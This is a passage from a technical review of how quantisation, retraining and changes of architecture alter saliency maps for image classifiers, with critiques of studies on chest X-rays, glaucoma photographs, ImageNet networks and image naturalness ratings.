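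Rogers and colleagues also conclude that quantised networks locate objects better, but the overlap with the labelled boxes improved by no more than 0.106 percentage points. For MobileNetV3, the deletion score fell from 7.56% to 1.53%, which suggests better maps, but the insertion score also fell, from 44.66% to 32.03%, which suggests worse ones. A general drop in the network's confidence would lower both scores even if the maps were just as good as before.

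Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2024), in *Quantization Effects on Neural Networks Perception*, simulated quantisation in six networks and compared their Grad-CAM++ maps on 10,000 ImageNet images. The Pearson correlations with the full-precision maps were:

| Network | 16 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
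| DenseNet-121 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The 16-bit results are surprisingly low. A 16-bit scale has 257 times as many steps as an 8-bit one, yet VGG-16's correlation is 0.88 at both precisions. As with DenseNet161, the conversion may have changed something besides the precision. Grad-CAM++ could also have magnified small differences, since its formula sometimes divides by a number close to zero.

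Kerkouri and colleagues also compared the saliency maps with outlines of the most noticeable object in each image, and reported an improvement at 16 bits that can't be real. Their metric scales both maps to a sum of 1 and adds up the smaller value at each pixel. For VGG-16, this overlap rose from 0.44 at full precision to 0.67 at 16 bits. But the 16-bit and full-precision maps overlap by 0.93, so replacing one with the other can change the overlap with any third map by at most 0.07. The team attributes the increase to the nature of the metric, but they seem to have scaled the maps differently in the two comparisons. The correlation with the outlines fell slightly, from 0.43 to 0.38.

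### Why some networks change more

Rabbi and colleagues attribute DenseNet161's stability to its dense connections, VGG19's stability to its plain sequence of convolutions, and EfficientNet-B0's instability to the way its depth, width and resolution grow together. These explanations are conjecture, because no experiment changed one of these features and kept the rest of the network the same. Kerkouri and colleagues attribute EfficientNet-B0's sensitivity to a plain sequence of convolutions, the same feature that Rabbi and colleagues credit for VGG19's stability, although many of EfficientNet-B0's blocks have shortcuts. In Kerkouri and colleagues' study, a DenseNet had the second-lowest correlation at 8 bits, though it was a smaller version, tested with a different saliency method and a different kind of quantisation.

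Another possible explanation is the per-channel filters that MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 both use. These often have only nine weights each, so rounding errors have less chance to cancel than in an ordinary filter with hundreds or thousands. This is also a guess, but quantising everything except those filters would test it.

Chung, Kim and Choi (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Quantization on Model Explainability*, examined where in the network the damage arises. They converted VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 to 4 bits layer by layer, starting near the input, and compared maps for 500 ImageNet images after each step. The activation error grew most in the middle layers of VGG-16 and the deep layers of the other two, but early layers disproportionately affected the maps. LRP maps changed less than those from Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients.

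Chung and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the early layers at higher precision. However, their procedure always quantised those layers first, when the maps were still identical to the originals and similarity could fall the most. Starting from the output end, or quantising only one layer per test, would separate the effect of a layer's position from the effect of the order in which it was quantised.

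When each weight is reduced to one bit, the saliency method's settings begin to matter. In *Gradient-Based Interpretability Methods and Binarized Neural Networks* (2021), plain gradient maps of one-bit and full-precision networks were hard to tell apart by eye. SmoothGrad maps of the one-bit networks were much less clear at the usual noise level of 20%, and almost random at 50%. They looked best at about 2% to 6%. Using the same noise level for both networks can therefore make the one-bit network's maps look worse than they need to.

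Tests without saliency maps can show whether a quantised network has lost some of the evidence it relied on. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that ResNets became steadily less sensitive to both shape and texture as their precision fell from 32 bits to 2. On an older test, which pits the shape of one object against the texture of another, the networks had instead appeared to favour shape more and more, even as their accuracy fell.

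### A vision transformer

None of the image comparisons of full-precision and quantised maps above used a vision transformer. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, built a small one that averages evidence from 196 image patches to get its class score, so its map is part of that calculation. He trained it on seven sets of medical images and converted it to 8 bits. Only about 240 of 964,920 predictions changed. Across 3,600 pairs of full-precision and 8-bit maps, the cosine similarity was 0.999955, the rank correlation 0.9944 and the overlap of the top 10% of patches 0.9692.

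The model was trained with simulated 8-bit rounding before conversion, so these figures compare simulated with actual integer arithmetic. They confirm that the conversion worked, a check that the DenseNet161 and VGG-16 results lack, but they don't show that transformers resist quantisation better than convolutional networks. The cosine similarity is also weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because every patch has a positive value in both maps.

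Running the same weights without rounding would give the missing full-precision map. Angelakis computed such maps during training, as targets for a penalty in two of his three versions of the model. The third version was trained without that penalty, so it would be the best one for testing how much 8-bit rounding changes a transformer's maps.

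## Different architectures on medical scans

Replacing an InceptionV3 with a DenseNet121 changes the layers, their connections and every weight, whereas pruning and quantisation keep most of a network's design. When a hospital makes this replacement, there is often hardly any change in accuracy, but doctors may see a different saliency map for a scan even when both networks give the same diagnosis.

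In 2020, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* examined how changing the architecture affects eight saliency methods on chest X-rays. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) published the study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* as *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*.

### Four tests on chest X-rays

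The preprint uses two public datasets. One has 10,675 X-rays, with a pixel-level outline of every pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The other has 14,863 X-rays, with boxes around areas of pneumonia. The two architectures performed about equally well on scans held back for testing. InceptionV3 had an AUC of 0.889 for pneumothorax and 0.936 for pneumonia, and DenseNet121 had 0.909 and 0.927. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a random diseased scan a higher score than a random healthy one.

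Seven of the methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The eighth, XRAI, divides the image into small regions, scores each region with Integrated Gradients, and builds the map by adding the highest-scoring regions first.

The localisation test compared the maps with the outlines and boxes. Software marks the most salient pixels first, then gradually lowers the threshold to mark more. At each step, precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outlined area that is marked. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 for a perfect map. For a random map, it is about equal to the share of the image inside the outline.

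| AUPRC | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI (best method) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all training outlines or boxes | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

Only XRAI clearly outperformed the average outline, which is the same image for every patient. On the pneumonia scans, SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients matched the boxes better when the network had random weights than after training. InceptionV3's maps matched the pneumothorax outlines better than DenseNet121's did, although DenseNet121 was the slightly better classifier.

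The other three tests used SSIM. For cascading randomisation, Arun and colleagues compared the trained InceptionV3's maps with those of a fully randomised one. A method passed if this SSIM was lower than the average for 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. For within-architecture consistency, which they call repeatability, they compared maps from two separately trained InceptionV3s. For cross-architecture agreement, which they call reproducibility, they compared maps from the InceptionV3 and the DenseNet121. For these last two tests, they give exact scores only for the best and worst methods, and say whether each of the others reached 0.5. Each cell below gives the result for pneumothorax, then pneumonia.

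| Method | Random pairs of maps, one network | Trained and random InceptionV3 | Two trained InceptionV3s | InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.239 / 0.200 | 0.250 / 0.173 | <0.5 / <0.5 | 0.169 / <0.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.314 / 0.315 | 0.565 / 0.253 | 0.176 / 0.270 | <0.5 / 0.184 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.239 / 0.212 | 0.306 / 0.230 | <0.5 / <0.5 | <0.5 / <0.5 |
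| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 0.501 / 0.600 | 0.567 / 0.324 | <0.5 / <0.5 | <0.5 / <0.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.435 / 0.542 | 0.430 / 0.369 | <0.5 / >0.5 | <0.5 / >0.5 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.359 / 0.299 | 0.355 / 0.234 | <0.5 / >0.5 | <0.5 / <0.5 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.627 / 0.564 | 0.409 / 0.494 | >0.5 / >0.5 | <0.5 / >0.5 |
| XRAI | 0.631 / 0.646 | 0.814 / 0.723 | 0.643 / 0.836 | 0.487 / 0.754 |

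No method passed all four tests. The scores for random pairs, which compare one network's maps of different patients, are a more useful yardstick than 0.5, but the team used them only for the randomisation test. On the pneumothorax scans, XRAI had the highest cross-architecture SSIM of any method, 0.487, but its random pairs scored 0.631. The plain gradient also scored lower across architectures than on random pairs. Smoothed Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM must have as well, because their random pairs scored above 0.487. So for at least half of the methods, maps of the same patient from two architectures were less similar than one architecture's maps of different patients.

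The architectures may still agree to some extent. Chest X-rays look much alike, and a network may leave its own pattern on every map, which would raise the score of two maps from the same network. A fairer baseline would pair InceptionV3's map of one patient with DenseNet121's map of another. If such pairs scored 0.40, a score of 0.487 would be evidence of some agreement about the individual patient.

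On the pneumonia scans, XRAI scores 0.754, well above its 0.646 for random pairs. However, the trained InceptionV3 and its random version score 0.723 on the same scan, so most of the agreement could come from the scan itself. XRAI's regions follow the image, so the same regions can appear in any network's map. On pneumothorax, a random network came closer to the trained one (0.814) than a retrained copy did (0.643). Shared regions can't fully explain that difference, because all three networks receive the same regions.

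The preprint also lists the same standard deviations for the random pairs and the random network for each of the eight methods in the pneumothorax data, so at least one of those columns probably contains a copying error.

On the pneumonia scans, saliency maps from two InceptionV3 networks agreed more with each other than with maps from a DenseNet121 for all eight methods. On the pneumothorax scans, this held for only five methods, and SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients showed the reverse. Architecture may not be the only cause of the gap, because both InceptionV3 networks started from the same ImageNet weights, apart from a new last layer, while the DenseNet121 started from different ones. Pretraining two InceptionV3s separately on ImageNet would show how much of their similarity comes from the shared starting weights. Each comparison also used only one pair of networks, so the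 significance tests account for variation between scans but not between training runs.

### Grad-CAM or XRAI

*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, the early version of the study, used rank correlation to compare five methods on the pneumonia scans. Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar across the two architectures, and those of SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients were the least similar.

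The later preprint gives a similar result for SmoothGrad, which has the lowest cross-architecture SSIM on the pneumonia scans, but it ranks XRAI first on both datasets. XRAI was already among the five methods in the early version, so the longer list of methods doesn't explain the change. The different metric might, because XRAI gives every pixel in a region the same value, which produces large flat areas that SSIM and rank correlation treat very differently. The networks also changed, since the early InceptionV3 had an AUC of 0.98. Computing both metrics on one set of maps would show whether the metric is responsible.

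*Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2024), a study of bone and joint X-rays, gives some support to the later ranking. Its reproducibility test used IoU rather than SSIM, and XRAI still scored highest, at 0.502. SmoothGrad scored lowest, at 0.250, and radiologists scored 0.613.

Grid size can't explain Grad-CAM's result in the chest X-ray study, because both networks end in a grid of 10 × 10 cells.

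### Four architectures and seven sectors of the eye

For *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) trained four architectures to recognise glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. These were VGG19, ResNet50, InceptionV3 and Xception, a relative of Inception that uses per-channel filters. The researchers trained five copies of each architecture, leaving out a different fifth of the 591 training images each time.

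Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, whose head is visible in the photographs as the optic disc. The team divided the disc into six sectors and treated the rest of the image as a seventh. They kept the pixels in each saliency map with at least 75% of its highest value, and scored each sector by the share of those pixels inside it. They computed the rank correlation between two networks over all 1,036 sector scores, seven for each of 148 test images. Moving a bright spot slightly within one sector leaves the scores unchanged, even where the same shift would lower a pixel-by-pixel metric.

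Of nine saliency methods, the team dropped guided backpropagation and Score-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM without gradients, because their maps changed too little when the networks learned from partly false labels. The results for the other seven were:

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Copies of VGG19, or of InceptionV3 | Medians mostly between 0 and 0.25, highest values near 0.5 |
| Copies of ResNet50, or of Xception | Higher medians, some values above 0.5 |
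| Two different architectures | About 0.125 on average for every pair |
| Trained network and random weights | At most about 0.25 in absolute value |

Every pair of architectures except ResNet50 and Xception also had some negative correlations.

A simplified case shows how little agreement 0.125 represents. Suppose every map puts all its bright pixels in one sector, and two networks choose the same sector for a share $p$ of the images. The correlation is then

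$$r = \frac{7p-1}{6}$$

For $r = 0.125$, $p$ is 0.25, so the networks would choose the same sector for 25% of images. Chance agreement would be about 14% if all seven sectors were equally likely, and about 16% with the unequal frequencies that the study reports for its own images.

Some of the disagreement may arise because each map explains the class that its own network predicted, right or wrong, so one map in a pair can explain "healthy" and the other "glaucoma". Going by the networks' accuracies, two architectures trained on the same data could predict different classes for at most 22% of the images.

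Sigut and colleagues conclude that changing the architecture affects the maps more than changing the training images. Their design partly supports this, because they trained the different architectures on identical images and the copies of one architecture on different training sets. But as in the chest X-ray study, copies of one architecture shared their ImageNet starting weights.

Saliency maps for VGG19 and InceptionV3 are not consistent enough within each architecture to show how large the architectural effect is. By the earlier formula, $r_{AB} = \rho\sqrt{r_A r_B}$, a cross-architecture correlation of 0.125 implies a $\rho$ of 0.5 if copies of each network correlate at 0.25. If the copies correlate at only 0.125, $\rho$ is 1 and there is no architectural effect.

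Switching between related saliency methods changed the maps less than switching networks did. Within one network, the median correlation was 0.943 between plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps, and 0.401 between plain gradient and Integrated Gradients maps. Grad-CAM and occlusion, which covers patches of the image and records how the prediction changes, correlated poorly with the other methods and with each other.

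### Comparing hit rates instead of maps

In *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of cross-architecture consistency that doesn't compare maps directly with each other. Their networks detect faults in scans: foreign objects such as clips or buttons on chest X-rays, and the left ventricular outflow tract on heart MRI. The tract appears in a certain view when the operator has placed the imaging plane badly.

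They score each saliency map with the Pointing Game, a version of pointing accuracy that also counts a peak within 15 pixels of the box around the fault as a hit. They train each architecture three times, average the hit rates, and take the difference of means (DoM):

$$\mathrm{DoM} = \left|\bar A_1 - \bar A_2\right|$$

where $\bar A_1$ and $\bar A_2$ are the average hit rates of the two architectures. A low value is supposed to mean that the saliency method is consistent. The method they favour, NormGrad, combines the size of the gradient and the size of the activations at each position in a layer. It has several variants, some of which merge maps from more than one layer. ResNet was a ResNet-50 for the MRI scans and a ResNet-34 for the X-rays.

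| Method | MRI: ResNet, EfficientNet-B0 | MRI: DoM | X-rays: ResNet, EfficientNet-B0 | X-rays: DoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.547, 0.569 | 0.022 | 0.545, 0.771 | 0.226 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.152, 0.318 | 0.166 | 0.640, 0.595 | 0.045 |
| NormGrad, one layer (1 × 1) | 0.479, 0.754 | 0.275 | 0.851, 0.850 | 0.001 |
| NormGrad, several layers (3 × 3) | 0.602, 0.607 | 0.005 | 0.845, 0.859 | 0.014 |

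The paper's summary lists a DoM of 0.001 on X-rays and 0.005 on MRI for NormGrad, but those figures come from two different variants. The variant with 0.001 on X-rays has 0.275 on MRI, one of the highest values in the study. Grad-CAM's DoM differs just as much between the two tasks, but it is higher on X-rays than on MRI. A method's DoM on one task is therefore a poor guide to its DoM on another.

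The smallest values are also too small to distinguish from random variation between training runs. The 0.005 comes from hit rates with standard deviations of 0.061 and 0.020 between runs. Even if both architectures had the same long-run average, their averages over three runs each would typically differ by about 0.03.

A DoM of zero is compatible with maps that never overlap. Suppose four X-rays each show one button, and every map marks a single spot, either the button or the patient's neck:

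| X-ray | Method P, both networks | Method Q, ResNet | Method Q, EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | button | button | neck |
| 2 | button | button | neck |
| 3 | neck | neck | button |
| 4 | neck | neck | button |
| Hit rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both methods have a DoM of 0, even though method P gives the two networks identical maps and method Q gives them maps with nothing in common on any X-ray. Two networks' maps can have nothing in common even with perfect hit rates. If every X-ray showed two buttons, one network's maps could always mark the left button and the other's the right.

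The DoM can also be 1 when the two networks' maps are almost the same, for example if one network's peak is always 15 pixels from the box and the other's is always 16.

The DoM gives only the minimum share of scans on which one network scores a hit and the other a miss. With hit rates of 0.851 and 0.850, that share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 29.9%. Ozer and colleagues defend the measure as a special case of maximum mean discrepancy, a general distance between two sets of numbers. The linear form they use depends only on the two averages, so it adds no information about individual scans. They could report the share of scans on which exactly one network scores a hit, along with the distance between the two peaks, without running new experiments.

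### Should the map depend on the image alone?

The measure is based on the premise that a saliency map should depend only on the image, not on the model. Taken literally, this would make the average pneumothorax outline an ideal explanation, even though it contains no information about any network. The outline is the same for every network, so it would have an SSIM of 1 in any comparison between architectures, and it locates the disease at least as well as most saliency methods.

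The premise conflicts with another experiment in the same paper. Ozer and colleagues treat it as a strength of NormGrad that its hit rate on X-rays rises from about 0.15 with random weights to 0.85 after training. If the maps depended on the image alone, training could not have changed them.

It is easier to defend the weaker premise that two accurate networks should both depend on the foreign object in an X-ray, because the object makes the label correct. But if an X-ray shows three clips, the networks may rely on different ones. The premise is less certain for the MRI scans, because a badly placed imaging plane may also alter other parts of the image.

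Sigut and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that if several parts of an image each contain enough information for the diagnosis, two networks can use different parts and be equally accurate, and a good saliency method should then give them different maps. They cite an experiment in which researchers covered more and more of the retina, starting from the optic disc, and found signs that networks can detect glaucoma from the area outside the disc. This suggests that the eye photographs contain redundant evidence, but it doesn't show that the four architectures relied on different parts of it.

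Arun and colleagues take a middle position. They accept that two models need not have the same map, but they want some robustness, because a study that uses saliency maps to support its model loses that support if an equally good model produces entirely different maps. This concern is fair when the map is used as evidence about the disease, but a doctor who wants to know why a particular network flagged a scan has no reason to prefer a map that another network would share.

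As with retrained copies, covering the regions where two maps disagree would help show whether the networks depend on different regions. The occlusion maps in the glaucoma study come close to such a test. If those maps differ between architectures, the networks probably depend on different regions. But the study pools them with the six other methods when it compares architectures, so we can't tell from its average of 0.125 whether the occlusion maps differ.

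### Saliency maps as segmentations

Ozer and colleagues also object to scoring saliency maps against outlines. They argue that cutting a map off at a threshold can create a misleading shape, and that SSIM is unsuitable for comparing a map with an annotation, which has no meaningful brightness or contrast. Neither objection undermines the chest X-ray study by Arun and colleagues, which they cite for its use of SSIM. That study scored maps against outlines with AUPRC, which covers all thresholds, and used SSIM only to compare maps with each other.

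A more serious problem is that an outline shows where the disease is, but the network may rely on evidence elsewhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and most of the tube can lie outside the outline. If a network relies on the tube, even a faithful saliency map would get a poor localisation score. If the InceptionV3 relied on the lung and the DenseNet121 on the tube, the difference in their scores would reflect the networks rather than the saliency method. Arun and colleagues list the tube as a limitation of their study.

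They also say they never assumed the classifiers had learned the outlines. Other researchers had published saliency maps as a way to locate disease, and the team ran the test to show how badly that can work. On this reading, the low AUPRC values are good evidence against using the maps as segmentations but weak evidence about their faithfulness. For finding the abnormality, the team recommends a network trained to outline or detect it, which requires training scans that someone has already marked.

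## Different architectures on photographs

Photographs vary much more than chest X-rays, and anyone can download accurate networks of many architectures that learned from the same photographs.

### Four networks on ImageNet

Ye and Farnia compared pretrained classifiers on 512 ImageNet photographs. ResNet34 and ResNet50 belong to the same family and differ mainly in depth. Swin-T is a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows, and ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network with a layout borrowed from transformers. For each pair of models, they measured the SSIM of the two saliency maps and the IoU of their top 500 pixels. They then smoothed both maps with SmoothGrad, averaging over 100 copies of the photograph with added noise of 15% of the pixel range. The first four rows compare two ResNet50s with each other.

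| Networks | Method | SSIM, before → after smoothing | Top-500 IoU, before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50s, separate halves of the training data | Plain gradient | 0.163 → 0.227 | 0.061 → 0.122 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 → 0.326 | 0.085 → 0.163 |
| Two ResNet50s, different training recipes | Plain gradient | 0.150 → 0.179 | 0.050 → 0.092 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.259 → 0.294 | 0.072 → 0.141 |
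| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | Plain gradient | 0.141 → 0.180 | 0.053 → 0.112 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.249 → 0.279 | 0.064 → 0.150 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Plain gradient | 0.095 → 0.140 | 0.025 → 0.068 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.172 → 0.202 | 0.031 → 0.088 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | Plain gradient | 0.102 → 0.167 | 0.035 → 0.079 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.208 → 0.258 | 0.041 → 0.109 |
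| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Plain gradient | 0.201 → 0.201 | 0.047 → 0.100 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.268 → 0.242 | 0.053 → 0.121 |

An IoU of 0.025 means that ResNet50 and Swin-T share about 24 of their 500 most salient pixels, compared with about 5 by chance. That is very little agreement for two networks that are both good at naming the object. However, two ResNet50s trained on different photographs share only about 57, so most of the disagreement is present even when the architecture stays the same.

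Replacing ResNet50 with ResNet34 hardly lowers the scores compared with changing the training recipe. The scores fall clearly only between ResNet50 and the two newer designs. Architecture may not be the only cause of that drop, since Ye and Farnia note that the recipes also differ in these pairs. In the first comparison, which serves as the baseline, each ResNet50 was trained on only 500,000 images, and two networks trained on the full set might agree more. Each row also comes from only one pair of networks.

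The plain gradient maps of Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, are more alike by SSIM than those of two ResNet50s, but less alike by top-500 IoU than those of the ResNet50s trained on separate halves. One possible reason is that both networks begin by cutting the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels, which could leave the same faint grid in all their gradient maps. A shared grid would raise SSIM without moving the brightest pixels to the same places. Comparing Swin-T's map of one photograph with ConvNeXt-T's map of another would test this, because SSIM would stay close to 0.2 if the grid were the reason.

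### High SSIM from coarse maps

Ye and Farnia tested Grad-CAM only on pairs of ResNet50s, so their results don't show how it behaves across architectures. They do show how misleading SSIM can be for coarse maps:

| Two ResNet50s | Method | SSIM | Top-500 IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate halves of the data | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.110 |
| | Grad-CAM++ | 0.874 | 0.127 |
| Different recipes | Grad-CAM | 0.729 | 0.070 |
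| | Grad-CAM++ | 0.725 | 0.047 |

With different recipes, Grad-CAM++ has nearly five times the SSIM of the plain gradient (0.725 against 0.150) but a slightly lower top-500 IoU (0.047 against 0.050).

Ye and Farnia attribute the high SSIM to concentrated, block-like patterns. The formula shows why such patterns raise SSIM. Ye and Farnia's window weights pixels by a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5, so a map that rises steadily by $g$ per pixel has a variance of about $2.25g^2$ inside the window. ResNet50's final grid has 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide after enlargement. If a map climbs from 0 to 1 over three cells, $g$ is 1/96 and the variance is about 0.00024, well below the formula's constant $C_2 = 0.0009$.

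Suppose two such maps slope in directions at right angles, so that their covariance is zero. The contrast and structure part of SSIM is then

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2} = \frac{0.0009}{0.00024+0.00024+0.0009} \approx 0.65$$

The same expression gives only 0.005 for random noise, but about 0.30 for the two smooth maps even if they slope in opposite directions. Maps this smooth vary so little within such a small window that the constant largely determines the value.

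Top-500 IoU has the opposite weakness, because the top 500 pixels fill less than half of one enlarged cell. If the peak is round, they form a disc with a radius of about 13 pixels. Moving the peak by 13 pixels lowers the IoU to about 0.24, and moving it by one cell lowers it to 0. Two maps that both mark a dog's head, one nearer the ear and the other nearer the nose, could therefore have an SSIM of 0.8 and no top pixels in common.

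The photograph may also have raised the SSIM. Ye and Farnia drew each Grad-CAM map as a coloured layer over the photograph, and they mention an SSIM setting for colour images. If they computed SSIM on these overlays, the fur, leaves and edges shared by both pictures would have raised the score however much the maps differed.

MoreauGrad, which produces robust maps with few salient pixels, had an SSIM of 0.621 on two ResNet50s but a top-500 IoU of only 0.118. The large empty areas in its maps would explain the gap.

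### Why smoothing raises most scores

Smoothing more than doubled the top-500 IoU in all eight comparisons between architectures and raised SSIM in six. In the other two, both between Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, SSIM stayed the same for plain gradients and fell for Integrated Gradients.

According to *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image approximates the average gradient around that image and filters out sharp local jumps. Suppose each network's map consists of a shared pattern with a variance of 1 and a jumpy part unique to that network, with a variance of 9. Two networks' maps then have a correlation of 0.1. If smoothing removes two thirds of the jumpy part's variance and doesn't change the shared pattern, the correlation rises to 0.25.

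A consistent difference between the models would remain after averaging. If ResNet50 relies on the dog and Swin-T on the lead, each does so in most of the noisy copies, so the smoothed maps still differ. The disagreement remaining in the table may therefore be better evidence than the disagreement before smoothing that the models use different features.

There are two reasons to be cautious about agreement between smoothed maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* points out that nobody knows whether the noise in gradient maps reflects real features of the network or a limitation of the method. The noise added to the photographs also hides fine texture, so both networks may rely on the same coarse shapes. The smoothed maps would then agree because the networks behave more alike on noisy photographs, and they would be weaker evidence about the clean one. It would help to check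 whether each network still predicts the same class for the noisy copies. Smoothing the maps of two different photographs would also show how much smoothing raises the similarity of unrelated maps.

### The stability bound and its price

The theorems by Ye and Farnia concern a much smaller change than a new architecture, namely replacing one training image. They define the distance of a map from the average map over all possible training sets, and the stability error is the most that this replacement can change that distance, averaged over the randomness of training. For plain gradients, they prove an upper limit $U$ that shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with $n$ training images and grows with the number of training steps. For SmoothGrad with noise $\sigma$, the limit is

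$$U\left(\frac{R}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c+1)}$$

where $R$ depends on the layers' weights, $\beta$ on how sharply the training loss curves, and $c$ on the size of the training steps. If every layer can stretch its input by a factor of at most 1, $R$ is $1/(k-1)$ for a network with $k$ layers. With 50 layers and $\sigma = 0.15$, $R/\sigma$ is 0.136. The exponent then decides how much smoothing helps. If $\beta c = 1$, the limit falls to 37% of $U$. If $\beta c = 99$, it falls only to 98%. The paper's introduction describes the improvement as a factor of $1/\sigma$, which is true only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. With very little noise, below about 0.02 in this example, SmoothGrad's limit is even higher than the plain gradient's.

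Ye and Farnia call the price of smoothing the fidelity error, the distance between the smoothed map and the original one. For an image with $m$ input values, they prove that it is at most

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $\Lambda$ again depends on the weights. In the 50-layer example $\Lambda$ is 49, and a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the limit is about 2,850. But neither map can be longer than 1 in this example, which means they can't differ by more than 2. At practical noise levels the theorem adds nothing to that, and the evidence for the trade-off comes from the experiments, in which the distance from the unsmoothed map rose steadily with the noise.

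Some of the gain in stability comes from the maps fading as noise increases. An identity in Ye and Farnia's proof implies that the length of a smoothed map is at most proportional to $1/\sigma$. With enough noise, every map approaches zero, so the distance between any two maps shrinks even if they mark different places. Fading affects SSIM and top-500 IoU less when each map is scaled separately, and on these metrics the benefit was greatest at a well-chosen noise level.

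The proofs also assume a plain stack of layers, so they don't cover ResNet's shortcuts or Swin-T's attention. The table is therefore the only evidence that smoothing makes saliency maps from different architectures more alike.

### Six frozen networks and sixty heads

In Re Depaolini and Hasson's experiment, the networks predict a rating instead of a class. Six image generators produced the images, and 25 people rated how natural each one looked. The team removed images whose prompts asked for something unrealistic, such as an illustration, and kept 1,367.

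The experiment used six networks already trained on other images. Their weights were frozen so that further training could not change them. Five of the networks were VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161 and EfficientNetB3, and the sixth was a ResNet50 trained by Barlow Twins, a method that needs no labels and teaches a network to represent two altered versions of an image similarly. Each frozen network was given ten heads, small stacks of fully connected layers trained to turn the network's features into a rating. The heads started from different random weights and used different splits of the images.

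The saliency maps show which regions of a photograph raise or lower its predicted rating. Grad-CAM, LIME and pixel masking produced the maps. Pixel masking covers squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels around each pixel and averages the resulting drops in the rating.

| Frozen network | Correlation with human ratings | Same, after removing image quality | Grad-CAM between heads: correlation, top-5% IoU | LIME between heads: correlation, top-5% IoU |
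|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.78, 0.41 | 0.85, 0.47 |
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.99, 0.77 | 0.88, 0.52 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.99, 0.77 | 0.83, 0.44 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.99, 0.81 | 0.85, 0.43 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.99, 0.77 | 0.86, 0.52 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.85, 0.46 | 0.76, 0.39 |

People don't agree perfectly about what looks natural, so a single trained network's correlation with their judgments could be at most about 0.74 to 0.78. The best networks reach about 80% of that limit.

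The within-architecture correlations of 0.99 are far higher than anything in the retraining studies, but freezing the features makes high values easy to reach. Grad-CAM takes a weighted sum of one layer's feature maps, and only the weights can differ between the ten heads because the maps are identical. Suppose the layer has two feature maps of four cells, (8, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 0). If one head weights them 1 and 2 and another weights them 2 and 1, the saliency maps are (10, 2, 2, 0) and (17, 1, 1, 0). These correlate at 0.99 although the heads rank the two features in opposite order. LIME doesn't use the feature maps, but the ratings it explains depend on the same frozen features.

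The Grad-CAM maps of the two ResNet50s that Ye and Farnia trained from scratch had an IoU of 0.110 for the top 1% of pixels, while heads on the frozen ResNet152 reached 0.77 for the top 5%. The gap is only a rough indication of how much freezing matters, because the tasks and the share of pixels differ.

The consistency of a network's Grad-CAM maps was also at best weakly related to its error across images. No correlation, positive or negative, was stronger than 0.14.

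### Weak agreement between the six

For Grad-CAM and LIME, the team averaged each network's ten maps and computed the rank correlation between the averages for every pair of networks. With Grad-CAM, agreement was low to moderate. DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3, ResNet152 and Barlow Twins tended to correlate positively with each other, and the two VGGs produced different maps from the rest. With LIME, agreement was low, and highest between the VGGs. With pixel masking, agreement was close to zero, except for a correlation of 0.35 between the VGGs. DenseNet161 and Barlow Twins are almost equally accurate, so similar accuracy does not guarantee similar maps.

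Variation between the heads can't explain this. By the formula for averaged maps, if single Grad-CAM maps from DenseNet161 correlate at 0.78, two independent averages of ten would correlate at about 0.97. But each frozen network comes from a single training run, and averaging over more heads can't remove the effect of that run. As with the ImageNet networks, a second ResNet152 trained from scratch might also have disagreed with the first.

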